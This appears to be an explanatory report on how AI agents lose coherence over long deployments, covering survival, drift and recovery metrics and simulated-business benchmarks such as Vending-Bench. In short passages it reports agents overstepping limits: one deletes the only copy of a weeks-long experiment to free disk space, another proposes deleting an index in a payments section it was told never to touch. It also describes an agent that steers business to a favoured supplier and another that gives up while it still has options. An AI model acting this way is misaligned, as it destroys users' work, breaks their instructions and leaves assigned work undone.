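# Measuring how AI agents lose coherence over days and weeks of deployment

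## What does it mean for an AI agent to lose coherence?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that runs in a loop. The model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again, until the work ends or someone stops it. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and order stock, and some of these jobs last for days or weeks. An agent that handles each small action well can still go wrong over that time. It may act on facts that are no longer true, fail to keep a promise it made days earlier, or repeat a useless action for hours. Researchers call this a loss of coherence. The field is young. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long work, and in most of its categories well over half the papers had appeared in 2026.

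### A day in a small shop

A hypothetical agent runs an online tea shop. At eight in the morning, ordinary software starts a large language model (LLM) and gives it a text containing standing instructions (keep the shop profitable, never sell below cost), a list of tools, and the night's orders. A tool is an action the model can request by writing a strictly formatted command, for example to send an email, change a price or look up the stock of green tea. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes its next command. Each pass through this loop is a step. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide for developers from the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents the same way, as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

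The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, instructions and memory, retries failed commands and restarts the agent after a crash. Chen and colleagues report a recurring finding that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness, and they list separating the two contributions as an unsolved problem. When the tea shop goes wrong, the cause may therefore be the harness as well as the model.

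By early afternoon the text has grown long. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at one time, called its context window, which engineers measure in tokens (words or parts of words). Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page of technical documentation, compares the window to working memory and gives its size as one million tokens for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2. The instructions, tool descriptions, emails and stock reports all take up space in it. A larger window only partly solves the problem, because models recall details less accurately as the window fills, an effect engineers call context rot.

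Before the window overflows, the harness can use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing the older part of a conversation with a summary so that the work can continue. At two o'clock, a one-paragraph summary replaces the morning's forty emails. It includes a new supplier's price but omits the agent's promise to send a customer, Mrs Okafor, a free replacement for a cracked teapot by Friday. Anthropic's guide warns that compaction can lose details whose importance only becomes clear later. A harness can also clear the window completely and start a fresh agent from a written handover. An engineer at Anthropic explains that this gives the agent a clean slate, but the handover must contain enough for it to continue the work.

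The remaining piece is external memory, which consists of files or a database outside the context window that the agent can write to and read from. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing a Pokémon video game, where it recorded its progress over thousands of game steps and read its notes after each context reset to carry on. If the tea-shop agent had written its promise about the teapot in a file at ten o'clock, it could have recovered the promise that afternoon by opening the file. The harness stops the model at six, and the next morning the model starts again with only the summary and notes from the day before.

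### Coherence, ability, reliability and alignment

An agent is coherent if its actions throughout a run fit its goal, the facts and its own earlier decisions. A run is one continuous attempt, from the agent's first action until the attempt ends or is cut off. Terms like "belief" and "forgetting" are shorthand here for what an agent's text and actions show, and imply nothing about whether it has an inner life.

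Published definitions of coherence differ. Chen and colleagues require an agent's actions to stay consistent with a single evolving picture of the goal and the plan. Read strictly, an agent could meet that standard while following a plan to sell tea that it does not have. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a simulation in which agents run an online store for a year, excludes this case by requiring purposeful behaviour that also adapts to accumulating evidence. Adaptation matters because coherence is easy to confuse with stubbornness. An agent that drops a supplier after a price rise is coherent even though it reverses an earlier decision, whereas an agent that drops the same supplier because the contract has vanished from its summary is not. Both agents send the same email, so an evaluator can distinguish them only by checking the log of the run.

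Losing coherence is different from being unable to do a step at all. If the model cannot write a valid order, the shop fails on the first day, and a long test is unnecessary. To check for ability, evaluators can give the model the same step in a fresh context with all the relevant facts. If it succeeds there but fails in week six of a run, something about the run caused the failure.

Reliability is whether an agent succeeds every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into consistency, robustness to disturbances, predictability and limits on harm, and treats all four as independent of ability. For example, it scores the consistency of outcomes as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, and an agent that succeeds half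 the time scores 0. Each of these attempts starts from a clean state, whereas coherence concerns what happens within one attempt, where step 900 starts from whatever steps 1 to 899 left behind. An agent that mistypes one price in a hundred and corrects each mistake is somewhat unreliable, but it is not losing coherence if its error rate is the same on day 50 as on day 1.

Alignment is about whether the agent pursues the right thing. A tea-shop agent that steers business to a favoured supplier month after month, keeping careful track of every favour, is perfectly coherent and badly misaligned. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that the classic fear of a powerful AI with the wrong goal presumes coherence of this kind. They wanted to know whether AI failures look more like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or more like accidents, so they ran the same tasks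 many times and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

An agent's error can be split into bias, which recurs in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. The share of error due to variance has been called "error-incoherence", and in 2025 models it was found to grow as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. It overlaps with incoherence, as this report uses the term, less than it seems to. If the tea-shop agent wrongly concluded in all thirty runs that the shop had closed on day 20, its error-incoherence would be zero, yet every run would be incoherent.

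### What incoherence looks like

An observer who reads the log of a run can recognise six forms. The examples are invented.

- False belief about the state of affairs: "The oolong arrived this morning, so I can promise delivery tomorrow." The oolong is still at sea.
- Forgotten commitment: "Dear Mrs Okafor, I have no record of a replacement teapot."
- Repetitive loop: the agent looks up the stock of jasmine tea, reads "12 boxes", and looks it up again, sixty times.
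- Goal drift, a gradual move away from the goal the agent was given: by the third week the agent spends its days perfecting the newsletter while the shelves empty.
- Malformed action: the agent sets the price of Earl Grey to "as above".
- Giving up: "The shop is beyond saving. I will take no further action." There is money in the bank and tea in the storeroom.

Researchers who classify agent failures have arrived at similar lists. *Sentry* (2026) has labels for malformed commands, repetition that yields no new information, stopping too early, and invented facts or tool results. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) also has a category for step loops, and it has another for agents that keep working after they have finished.

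A single malformed command is a slip, but it becomes incoherence if the agent keeps sending it or carries on as though it had worked. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a case in which the computer refuses a command for lack of permission, the agent misses the error message, and it then issues further commands that depend on a change that never took place. In another case from the paper, a user tells an agent never to touch the payments section of a database, but the agent later proposes deleting an index there as part of a clean-up step. The instruction was still in the interaction history, so a larger context window would not have helped. An agent can therefore "forget" an instruction even without compaction.

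Why false beliefs accumulate is easier to see with a little notation. *Beyond Memory*, a paper of October 2026, starts from the fact that an agent's actions change the world while new observations overturn its earlier inferences. What the agent needs at time *t* is a belief state,

b_t(s) = P(s_t = s | h_t),

that is, the probability that the world is in state *s*, given the history *h_t* of everything the agent has done and observed. *Beyond Memory* (2026) argues that storing more history does not by itself supply this. If the tea-shop log contains "20 boxes" on Monday and fifteen sales since, the figure that matters is five, and it appears nowhere in the log.

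The forms of coherence loss can also be hard to tell apart. In one MerchantBench run, an agent using the model Qwen3.7-Max decided on day 282 that the exercise would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its store, with 83 days still to go, and corrected the mistake only after the simulated date had passed. It seemed to have given up, but it was acting on a false belief. A Kimi K2.6 agent did give up. On day 104 it judged that its store could not recover, though it still had workable options, and it then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 opportunities to act. Idleness alone is weak evidence of lost coherence, since an agent may be right to do nothing while it waits for a delivery.

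### Four clocks

What counts as a long run depends on how length is measured. One measure is the number of steps or tokens, which reflects how much the agent does and reads. Another is the number of simulated days that pass inside a test. A third is real elapsed time. The fourth is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. This is the basis of the 50% time horizon, the task length at which an agent's predicted chance of success is one half.

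Agents can run for the same length of time but take very different numbers of steps. Every agent in MerchantBench faces the same 365 simulated days and may act once every twelve simulated hours. In the simpler of the two harnesses that Shi and colleagues tried, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 7,257 tool calls, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 660.

In real-world work, an agent can be active only in short bursts over several weeks. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a stock-ordering agent that collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for the goods. By contrast, *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) cites a project in which Claude Opus 4.6 took a few days to build a Boltzmann solver, a program for calculations in cosmology, and estimates the equivalent human effort at months to years. The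 table compares these two examples with a run of the vending-machine simulation introduced in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025). An asterisk marks a rough guess, for illustration only.

| Run | Steps or tokens | Simulated days | Real elapsed time | Human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending machine (Backlund and Petersson) | up to 2,000 messages, about 25 million tokens | up to 222 | 5–10 hours | 5 hours (one person's session, for comparison) |
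| Stock order (Prakash) | a few dozen steps* | none | over three weeks | an hour or two* |
| Cosmology program (Osmani) | thousands of steps* | none | a few days | months to years |

Whether to measure time in tokens or calendar days depends on what goes wrong. The context window fills up as the agent processes tokens, but prices change over calendar time, even when the agent is idle. Over three real weeks, a supplier can raise its price, a server can crash, and engineers can change the agent's code. In a simulated year that takes an afternoon to run, these events happen only if the designers include them.

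### Schulman's suggestion

Backlund and Petersson were partly motivated by a May 2024 interview, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. In it, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that models were already very clever from one token to the next, but were less useful than they could be because five minutes later they were no longer working in a way that fitted the user's broader aims. Schulman partly agreed. He said better performance on long tasks "might go quite far", and he expected it to come from training on longer projects and from models that recover better from their errors. But he also named other weaknesses, including handling ambiguity and thinking hard about a problem, and he did not expect coherence alone to be enough. In February 2025, Backlund and Petersson wrote that Schulman had speculated that long-term coherence was the missing piece, which is a stronger claim than he made.

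Models can now work for much longer than five minutes. Osmani mentions internal tests at Anthropic, announced in autumn 2025, in which a Claude Sonnet model wrote code on its own for more than thirty hours. That fits Schulman's hope, but it doesn't show whether coherence was what earlier models lacked, because the models had also improved in many other ways over the same months.

### A long task and a long deployment

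Thirty hours of programming is one long piece of work, and at the end someone can run the program and see whether it works. Chen and colleagues define a task as needing both a desired end state and a criterion for checking it. The tea shop has neither, and its work is an endless stream of small jobs. Nearly all of them are easy, but the work is difficult because each job affects later ones. Shi and colleagues designed MerchantBench around this dependence. A new order ties up cash immediately, while refunds and bad reviews arrive later and lower the store's rating, which reduces demand for every other product on sale. To respond well, the agent must connect today's complaint with a decision it made long ago, which may no longer be in its context window.

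Success at programming is therefore limited evidence that an agent can run a shop, and the reverse is also true. A programming agent can repair a bad component before anyone sees it, since only the finished program counts, but a single fault it misses may make the whole program fail. An agent running a shop can lose a sale one day and still make sales the next, but its mistakes reach customers the same day, and a customer may not wait for a second attempt. A shop also has no final test, so anyone who wants to say when its agent lost coherence has to decide beforehand which lapses count and how long the agent has to correct them.

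## Which metrics capture the loss of coherence, and how are they calculated?

A pass or fail at the end of a month doesn't show whether an agent went wrong on day 2 or day 29, or whether it corrected its mistakes in between. According to Chen and colleagues, outcome scores across the field become less informative as runs lengthen, so researchers have begun to score what happens during the run. These metrics fall into three groups, which measure how long an agent lasts before it first goes badly wrong, how fast its behaviour changes, and how soon it returns to useful work.

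### Time to first serious incoherence

Suppose an evaluator starts ten identical tea shops, each with its own copy of the same agent, and lets them run for 30 simulated days. The evaluator decides beforehand to count a lapse as serious if it costs the shop money and the agent does not fix it within a day. In five runs, the first serious lapse comes on days 4, 9, 9, 15 and 22. The other five runs have had no serious lapse when the test ends on day 30.

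Statisticians call the five intact runs censored. Each would have lasted more than 30 days, but nobody knows how much more. Averaging only the failures gives 59/5 = 11.8 days, which is badly misleading because it leaves out the better half of the runs. The usual remedy, borrowed from medical trials and engineering, is to divide the number of failures by the total time during which a failure could have happened. The failed runs contribute 59 days of this exposure and the intact runs 150:

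hazard rate = 5 / (59 + 150) = 5/209 ≈ 0.024 per day

If the hazard stays constant, the mean time to failure is its inverse, about 42 days. No run lasted that long, so this estimate assumes that the daily risk of failure is no higher on day 40 than on day 10. It is also based on only five failures, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, at about 0.008 to 0.056 per day for the hazard, or 18 to 129 days for the mean.

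A survival curve needs no constant hazard. It shows the estimated share of runs still intact at each time, and the evaluator builds it by multiplying together the shares that got through each day on which something failed:

| Day | Runs at risk | First serious lapses | Share still intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 = 0.9 |
| 9 | 9 | 2 | 0.9 × 7/9 = 0.7 |
| 15 | 7 | 1 | 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6 |
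| 22 | 6 | 1 | 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5 |

This is the Kaplan–Meier method, which is useful when runs stop at different times. If a power cut had ended one of the intact runs on day 12, that run would still have counted as at risk on days 4 and 9. Only six runs would have been at risk on day 15, and the curve would have ended at 0.47. The method assumes that the reason a run stops is unrelated to how the agent is doing. If an operator switches off shops that look hopeless and records them as censored, the agent will seem more reliable than it is.

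The area under the curve up to day 30 is 20.9 days. This is the restricted mean survival time, the average number of days an agent stays intact during the first 30. Unlike the 42-day figure, it requires no assumption about what happens after day 30.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these tools to 84,540 short runs. They adapted the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait and get two. At each of twenty steps an agent could wait or eat, and eating ended the run. About 82% of the agents waited to the end, and the restricted mean was 16.5 steps. They also report a "median" time to failure of 17 steps, which cannot be the median of the survival curve because the curve never fell to one half during the test. It is also debatable whether eating the sweet is incoherent, since some of the agents had instructions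 to play a child who craves marshmallows.

An agent can complete a test without failing and still have a high failure rate. Five 30-day runs without a failure give 150 days of exposure. If the hazard *h* is constant, the chance of seeing no failure in that time is e^(−150*h*). This falls to 5% when *h* is about 3/150 = 0.02 per day, which is therefore the 95% upper bound. An agent with that hazard would fail in 45% of its 30-day runs, but would still have a 5% chance of completing all five without a failure. Lowering the bound to 0.001 per day would take about 3,000 days without a failure, or a hundred 30-day runs. Even then, the runs would provide no direct evidence about failures after day 30.

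The hazard can also appear to change when it has not. Suppose half the shops are easy, with a hazard of 1% a day, and half are hard, with 10%. The average hazard starts at 5.5%, but the hard shops fail sooner, so mostly easy ones remain by day 30 and the average has fallen to about 1.5%, even though no agent has become safer. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a more general version of this result for the curves that researchers commonly fit to success on tasks of different lengths. Even a perfectly measured curve of this kind cannot rule out that the hazard rises within each task.

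Zhao's remedy is to run the same task more than once. Suppose half of all runs survive the month. This could happen because every shop gives its agent an even chance, or because agents always survive in half the shops and never in the rest. One run per shop can't distinguish these cases, but with two, both runs survive in about a quarter of the shops in the first case and half in the second. Agreement between repeated runs therefore helps separate cases that have the same average, although it can mislead if the runs share a fault, such as the same broken server.

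### Drift rate

An agent can get worse for weeks without committing a lapse that counts as serious. To detect this, the evaluator can repeat a test during the run and fit a line to the scores. Suppose that at the end of each week the tea-shop agent answers the same kinds of question about its stock, its debts and its open promises, and scores 90, 88, 85, 81 and 76 out of 100. The drift rate is the slope of the best-fitting line,

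slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where *t* is the week, *y* is the score and a bar marks an average. Here it comes to −35/10, a loss of 3.5 points a week.

A slope combines the effects of everything that changed. If the agent learns which suppliers are honest while losing track of its promises, the two effects may cancel out and give a slope of zero. A growing shop also makes the questions harder. A fresh, fully informed copy of the agent can again serve as a control. If the fresh copy scores 90 in week 5 and the long-running one scores 76, the long run has lowered the score by 14 points. If both score 76, the test has become harder. Scoring promises separately from the choice of suppliers would help separate forgetting from learning.

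Censoring, where some runs end early, can also distort the average. Suppose one agent's shop scores 90 every week and another's scores 60 until it goes bankrupt in week 3. The average then rises from 75 to 90, though neither agent has improved. Fitting a slope to each run separately avoids this.

Other drift measures compare the agent's behavior with a record of how it behaved at the start, so an operator can calculate them during a live deployment, where nobody knows the right answers. If the agent spends 50% of its actions on checking stock, 30% on email and 20% on prices in its first week, and 20%, 30% and 50% in its fourth, half the sum of the absolute differences gives a distance of 0.3. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) argues for such automatic signals on the grounds that human raters, judging whether an agent still sounds like itself, notice a change only some time after it has begun.

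The most elaborate example is the Agent Stability Index from *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026). It takes an agent system's first 20 interactions as a baseline and combines twelve measures, including the similarity of answers to equivalent questions, the order of tool calls and how often people have to step in. A score of 1 means perfect stability. An alarm goes off when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

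Rath reports that task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones. These figures come from a simulation without real agents, so they cannot show how common drift is. Some of the reported harm is also built into the index. For example, drifting systems needed more human intervention, but needing more intervention itself lowers a system's score.

A more serious problem is that distance from early behaviour doesn't distinguish improvement from decay. If a tea-shop agent finds a reliable supplier, it will stop sending reminders and start adjusting prices, and the stability index will fall just as it would if the agent had forgotten about its stock. An agent that has repeated one useless action since the first morning will score as perfectly stable. A large distance is a good reason to read the log, but it is weak evidence of decay until someone has read it.

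### Recovery

The simplest model of recovery has two states. A coherent agent goes wrong at the failure rate λ, and an incoherent one returns to useful work at the recovery rate μ. Over a long period, agents must enter and leave the incoherent state equally often. If *A* is the share of time spent coherent, then *A*λ = (1 − *A*)μ, and so

*A* = μ / (λ + μ).

With the tea shop's failure rate of 0.024 per day and a mean recovery time of two days (μ = 0.5), *A* is about 95%, and the agent would have roughly eight lapses and lose about 17 days over a year. Halving the recovery time would raise *A* exactly as much as halving the failure rate, so a harness that catches mistakes quickly can help as much as a model that makes fewer.

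The two-day average recovery time counts only the agents that recovered. Suppose the evaluator let the five failed shops continue to day 30. Three agents recovered, after 1.5, 2 and 2.5 days. The other two, which failed on days 9 and 22, were still incoherent on day 30, after 21 and 8 days. Including their time gives three recoveries in 35 incoherent days, a rate of 0.086 per day, and lowers the coherent share from 95% to 78%.

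Published recovery times can understate how long errors last when they leave out errors from which the agent never recovered. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) marked 1,403 errors in the logs of agents that used computers and websites, and found that the agents recovered from 725 of them without outside help. The median recovery took two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. These medians exclude errors from which the agent did not recover within the run, which made up two thirds of the errors on web tasks.

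Recovery rates also depend on what counts as one error. Duan and colleagues count repeated failures at the same thing as a single error. *ReflectPO* (2026) counts every erroneous step, and reports that a small model, Qwen3-8B, recovered from 18.7% of them. The tasks and models differed too, so the gap between 52% and 19% does not measure how much better one agent is at recovering. A recovery rate can also hide wasted effort. In the survival game of *ASIWorld* (2026), most agents eventually got past explicit errors, but weaker ones often did so by retrying until a command happened to work. The same agents skipped steps when no error message reminded them, and recovery rates leave out omissions that nobody notices.

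The two-state model assumes that an agent can always recover from an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) adds a third state for irreversible damage. In its example, which uses assumed rather than measured probabilities, an error-free run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance per step of becoming irreversible. Without recovery, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of correcting an existing error, about 60% do.

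*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) estimates this kind of model from agent logs. Its method sorts steps into states such as planning or reading a result, counts the moves between states, and calculates the chance of reaching success within any given number of steps. If a run stops early, the method still counts the moves made before that point. On controlled test data, the calculated success curves stayed within about five percentage points of the observed ones, but the method has not yet been tested on logs from the standard agent benchmarks.

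### Longer tasks instead of longer runs

Comparing an agent's success on short and long tasks is cheaper than following it for a month. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by the time a person would need: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and more than 2 hours. Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses, which gave 23,392 completed attempts.

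Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. In the basic harness, its average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 59.8% on medium ones and 50.5% on long ones, then rose slightly to 52.1% on the longest. A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that *k* attempts all succeed, and a reliability decay curve plots it against task length. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier result in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of customer-service tasks but passed all eight attempts in only 25%. If every task had been equally hard, the eight-attempt figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. Some tasks must therefore have been reliably easy for the model and others reliably hard, which is the same hidden variation in difficulty that Zhao warns about.

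The graceful degradation score gives credit for partial work. Each task has three to six subtasks with weights that add up to 1, and the score is the sum of the weights of the subtasks the agent completes. In one programming task, finding the cause of a slow database query earns 0.25, fixing it 0.35, keeping the data intact 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that completes only the first two subtasks would get 0.60, whereas pass-fail grading would give it 0. The average score fell from 0.81 on short tasks to 0.59 on the longest. It fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. Documents that take a person most of an hour may need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, so human time is a poor measure of task length for such work.

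The variance amplification factor (VAF) divides the variance of success across the two longer groups of tasks by the variance across the two shorter ones. The four strongest models had factors between 2.37 and 2.60, and the weakest had 0.26. Average success rates explain this pattern more simply than Khanal and colleagues' conclusion that a high factor is a sign of capability. When the outcome is pass or fail, its variance is about *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average success rate, and this is greatest when *p* is one half. The variance therefore rises when a model's success rate drops from 91% to 73%, but falls when the rate drops from 18% to 5%. As the table shows, factors calculated from the average success rates alone are close to the reported ones.

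| Model | Success, shortest tasks | Success, longest tasks | Partial credit, longest tasks | VAF | Ratio expected from averages | "Meltdowns", longest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 93.9% | 82.8% | 0.89 | 2.60 | 2.44 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 79.8% | 0.87 | 2.49 | 2.24 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 93.9% | 79.8% | 0.84 | 2.48 | 2.82 | 4% |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 94.9% | 66.7% | 0.73 | 2.37 | 2.35 | 0% |
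| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.5% | 0.60 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 0% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 55.6% | 0.70 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.7% | 54.5% | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 34.3% | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0% |
| Mistral Nemo | 53.5% | 8.1% | 0.23 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.3% | 8.1% | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0% |

The last column comes from a measure called the meltdown onset point, which is meant to find the step at which an agent's behaviour falls apart. It takes the latest five tool calls and calculates their entropy,

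H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i,

where p_i is the share of calls that went to tool *i*. A meltdown begins when H rises above 1.711 bits. An agent that uses only one tool has an entropy of zero, and three tools used equally give log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, so the alarm can go off only when an agent uses at least four different tools in quick succession. The jasmine-tea agent, looking up the same stock sixty times, would never trigger it. Reading a file, searching the web, editing the file and running a test would, although that may be sensible work.

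This makes it hard to accept Khanal and colleagues' claim that the best models melt down most, which they call a paradox. Perhaps the best models just use more tools. To check, people would have to label real meltdowns and compare them with the alarms, which Khanal and colleagues left for later work.

They also argue that success falls faster than it would if every step carried the same independent risk. Qwen3 30B's results fit this claim. It solved 75.8% of short tasks. If long tasks are four times as long, it should have solved 0.758⁴, or 33%, of them, but it solved 22%. On the same calculation, however, eight of the ten models did better than predicted on long tasks. A stronger objection is that some of the decline comes from long tasks being harder from the start, not from agents losing coherence over time. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's attempts that ended before the agent had completed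 even the first subtask grew from 1% on short tasks to 25% on the longest.

The second harness gave agents a notepad whose contents they saw at every step. It didn't help any of the models on the two longer groups of tasks, and Kimi K2.5's partial-credit score fell by 0.14. In a trial run, three models on free accounts used up their daily allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones. This biased censoring inflated their apparent success by up to 15%.

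Newer models have overtaken these ten, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Attempts ended after at most 70 steps, and the harness stopped any agent that made the same call three times within six steps. Even with better models, the experiment could therefore only show how success varies with task size over a few dozen steps, not what happens to an agent in its third week.

### Deciding that a lapse is serious

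In some simulations, researchers measure the time until an event that can be identified without a judge. Backlund and Petersson, for example, counted the days until sales stopped in their simulated vending-machine business. Most lapses require someone to apply a rule that specifies what damage counts, how much time is allowed for repair, and whether the measured time ends when the agent makes the mistake or when the effects appear.

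A small change to such a rule can change every number. Suppose the evaluator of the ten tea shops gives agents three days to correct a lapse instead of one. The three agents that recovered within 2.5 days no longer count as having failed, and if nothing else went wrong, their runs are now intact to day 30. That leaves two failures in 271 days, so the mean time to failure rises from 42 days to about 136. The recovery rate drops to zero, because the only lapses that still count are the two that nobody corrected. Both metrics change even though the agents' behavior is the same. Comparing two agents therefore requires setting the rule first, and publishing results for several time limits would show whether the ranking depends on the limit.

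The choice of which moment to count as the failure matters just as much. Wang and colleagues had copies of Claude read the logs of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and mark where each error began and where it became visible. The median error began 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before it became visible was another 67% of the run. In a month-long run, those proportions would put the start of the error in the first week and its visible effects in the last. In 37 of 88 runs that people had already labelled, Claude's labels placed the origin earlier than the step those people had judged decisive. Wang and colleagues also found that 26 of 58 failed runs in one collection had ended when a model provider's content filter stopped the leading agent. The harness then produced a final answer that no agent had given. Such a run counts as a failure if the question is whether the whole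 system works, but someone measuring the agent's own coherence might treat it as censored.

People who apply the same rule for identifying mistakes agree fairly well. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), two annotators independently read each of 2,518 runs. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, and led away from any path to a solution. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one occurred. But about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point. The trouble built up gradually, so the time to first failure in those runs depends partly on the rule.

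Reading every log by hand is slow, so evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Rahman and colleagues tested six such judges on 600 programming runs, of which 306 had failed. GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but only 61% of the runs it flagged had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 32%, and 66% of the runs it flagged had failed. Those rates imply about 412 reported failures with GPT-5.5 and 147 with Claude Opus 4.6, so changing the judge could change an agent's reported failure count almost threefold. No judge found the exact step of the failure in more than a third of the failed runs in programming or computer use. A survival curve based on model judges therefore needs a sample of human labels to correct it.

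In the same study, recovery looks very different depending on whether it means returning to correct steps or solving the task. In software engineering, a wrong step followed a correct one 3.0% of the time, and a second wrong step followed the first 40.4% of the time. Under the two-state model, these rates imply that agents are on track in about 95% of their steps. The figure for computer use is about 89%. Yet only 30.5% of runs solved the task after a first mistake. An agent can return to sensible steps and still fail because, for example, it is working from a ruined file.

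### Worst runs and spread

The average time to failure doesn't show how failures are distributed over time. With a constant hazard and a mean of 42 days, 21% of runs fail within the first ten days. Anyone deciding how often to check on an agent needs to know the early failure rate more than the mean.

Average profit can hide large differences between runs. If ten shops each earn $1,000, their average profit is the same as if eight earned $1,500 and two lost $1,000. An owner with only one shop would have good reason to prefer the first case. Evaluators can show the difference by publishing the result of every run, or at least the middle half of the results and the worst one.

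The worst run is hard to interpret without the number of runs, because larger batches tend to have worse ones. In a batch of ten shops with the tea shop's hazard, the earliest failure comes after about four days on average. In a batch of a hundred, it comes after about ten hours, even though each agent is just as good. A company that tests ten copies and then deploys a hundred will probably see a worse run than any in its test.

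Some damage doesn't show up in the averages at all. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished its task, and the benchmark recorded a success. In the two-state model, that agent would count as coherent again at its next sensible step. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions across all the runs, three quarters of them irreversible.

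## What did the first simulated business reveal?

In 2024, when Backlund and Petersson began planning a test of long-running agents, most benchmarks consisted of single questions, and according to Petersson, basically none tested long tasks. They had founded Andon Labs, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, and wanted to know whether an agent could build up money over a long period. They looked for about the simplest business there is, and in February 2025 they published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. Any adult could do each of the jobs involved, so when a run collapses after two months, the most likely cause is something that happened during the run. Much stronger models have since replaced the nine they tested.

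### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine's location. It searches the web for wholesalers, emails them to ask for prices, places orders and waits for the goods. Other language models write the suppliers' replies, and nobody instructed them to cheat or obstruct. A sub-agent, a second agent that takes orders from the first, fills the machine, sets prices and collects cash. In Project Vend, the real version that Anthropic later hosted in its offices, people did that work.

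A formula determines how much the simulated customers buy, as Backlund and Petersson explained in *Autonomous Organizations*, an August 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. A language model first estimates each product's price elasticity, meaning how strongly its sales respond to its price. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a price 10% above normal cuts sales by 20%. A simple linear model then calculates the day's sales, adjusting for weekends, weather and chance.

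At each step the model sees at most the last 30,000 tokens of the run. Older text drops out without being summarized. To keep a supplier's address for longer, an agent has to save it with one of three tools: a scratchpad, a store for labelled facts, or a database that it can search by meaning. Backlund said in the interview that agents mostly added notes to the scratchpad and never went back to look anything up.

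If the model replies without using a tool, the harness sends it a fixed reminder to continue its mission. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times, and one person played once with the same tools. The score is net worth, which counts cash plus unsold goods at their purchase price.

| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Mean units sold | Mean days until sales stop |
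|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 86 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 8 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with more than two and a half times as much as the person. It also noticed that sales rose on certain days, which the person missed. Yet in its worst run it sold nothing. The person negotiated prices, tried many different products and looked up sales statistics, and afterwards thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however often they played. That may well be true, but they played only once, which isn't enough to confirm it.

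Most of the weaker models had one or two good runs and several that failed almost immediately. GPT-4o mini sold more items than the person but priced them too low, and only two of its five runs made money. Gemini 1.5 Flash did well in one run, but its other four failed within days and sold nothing.

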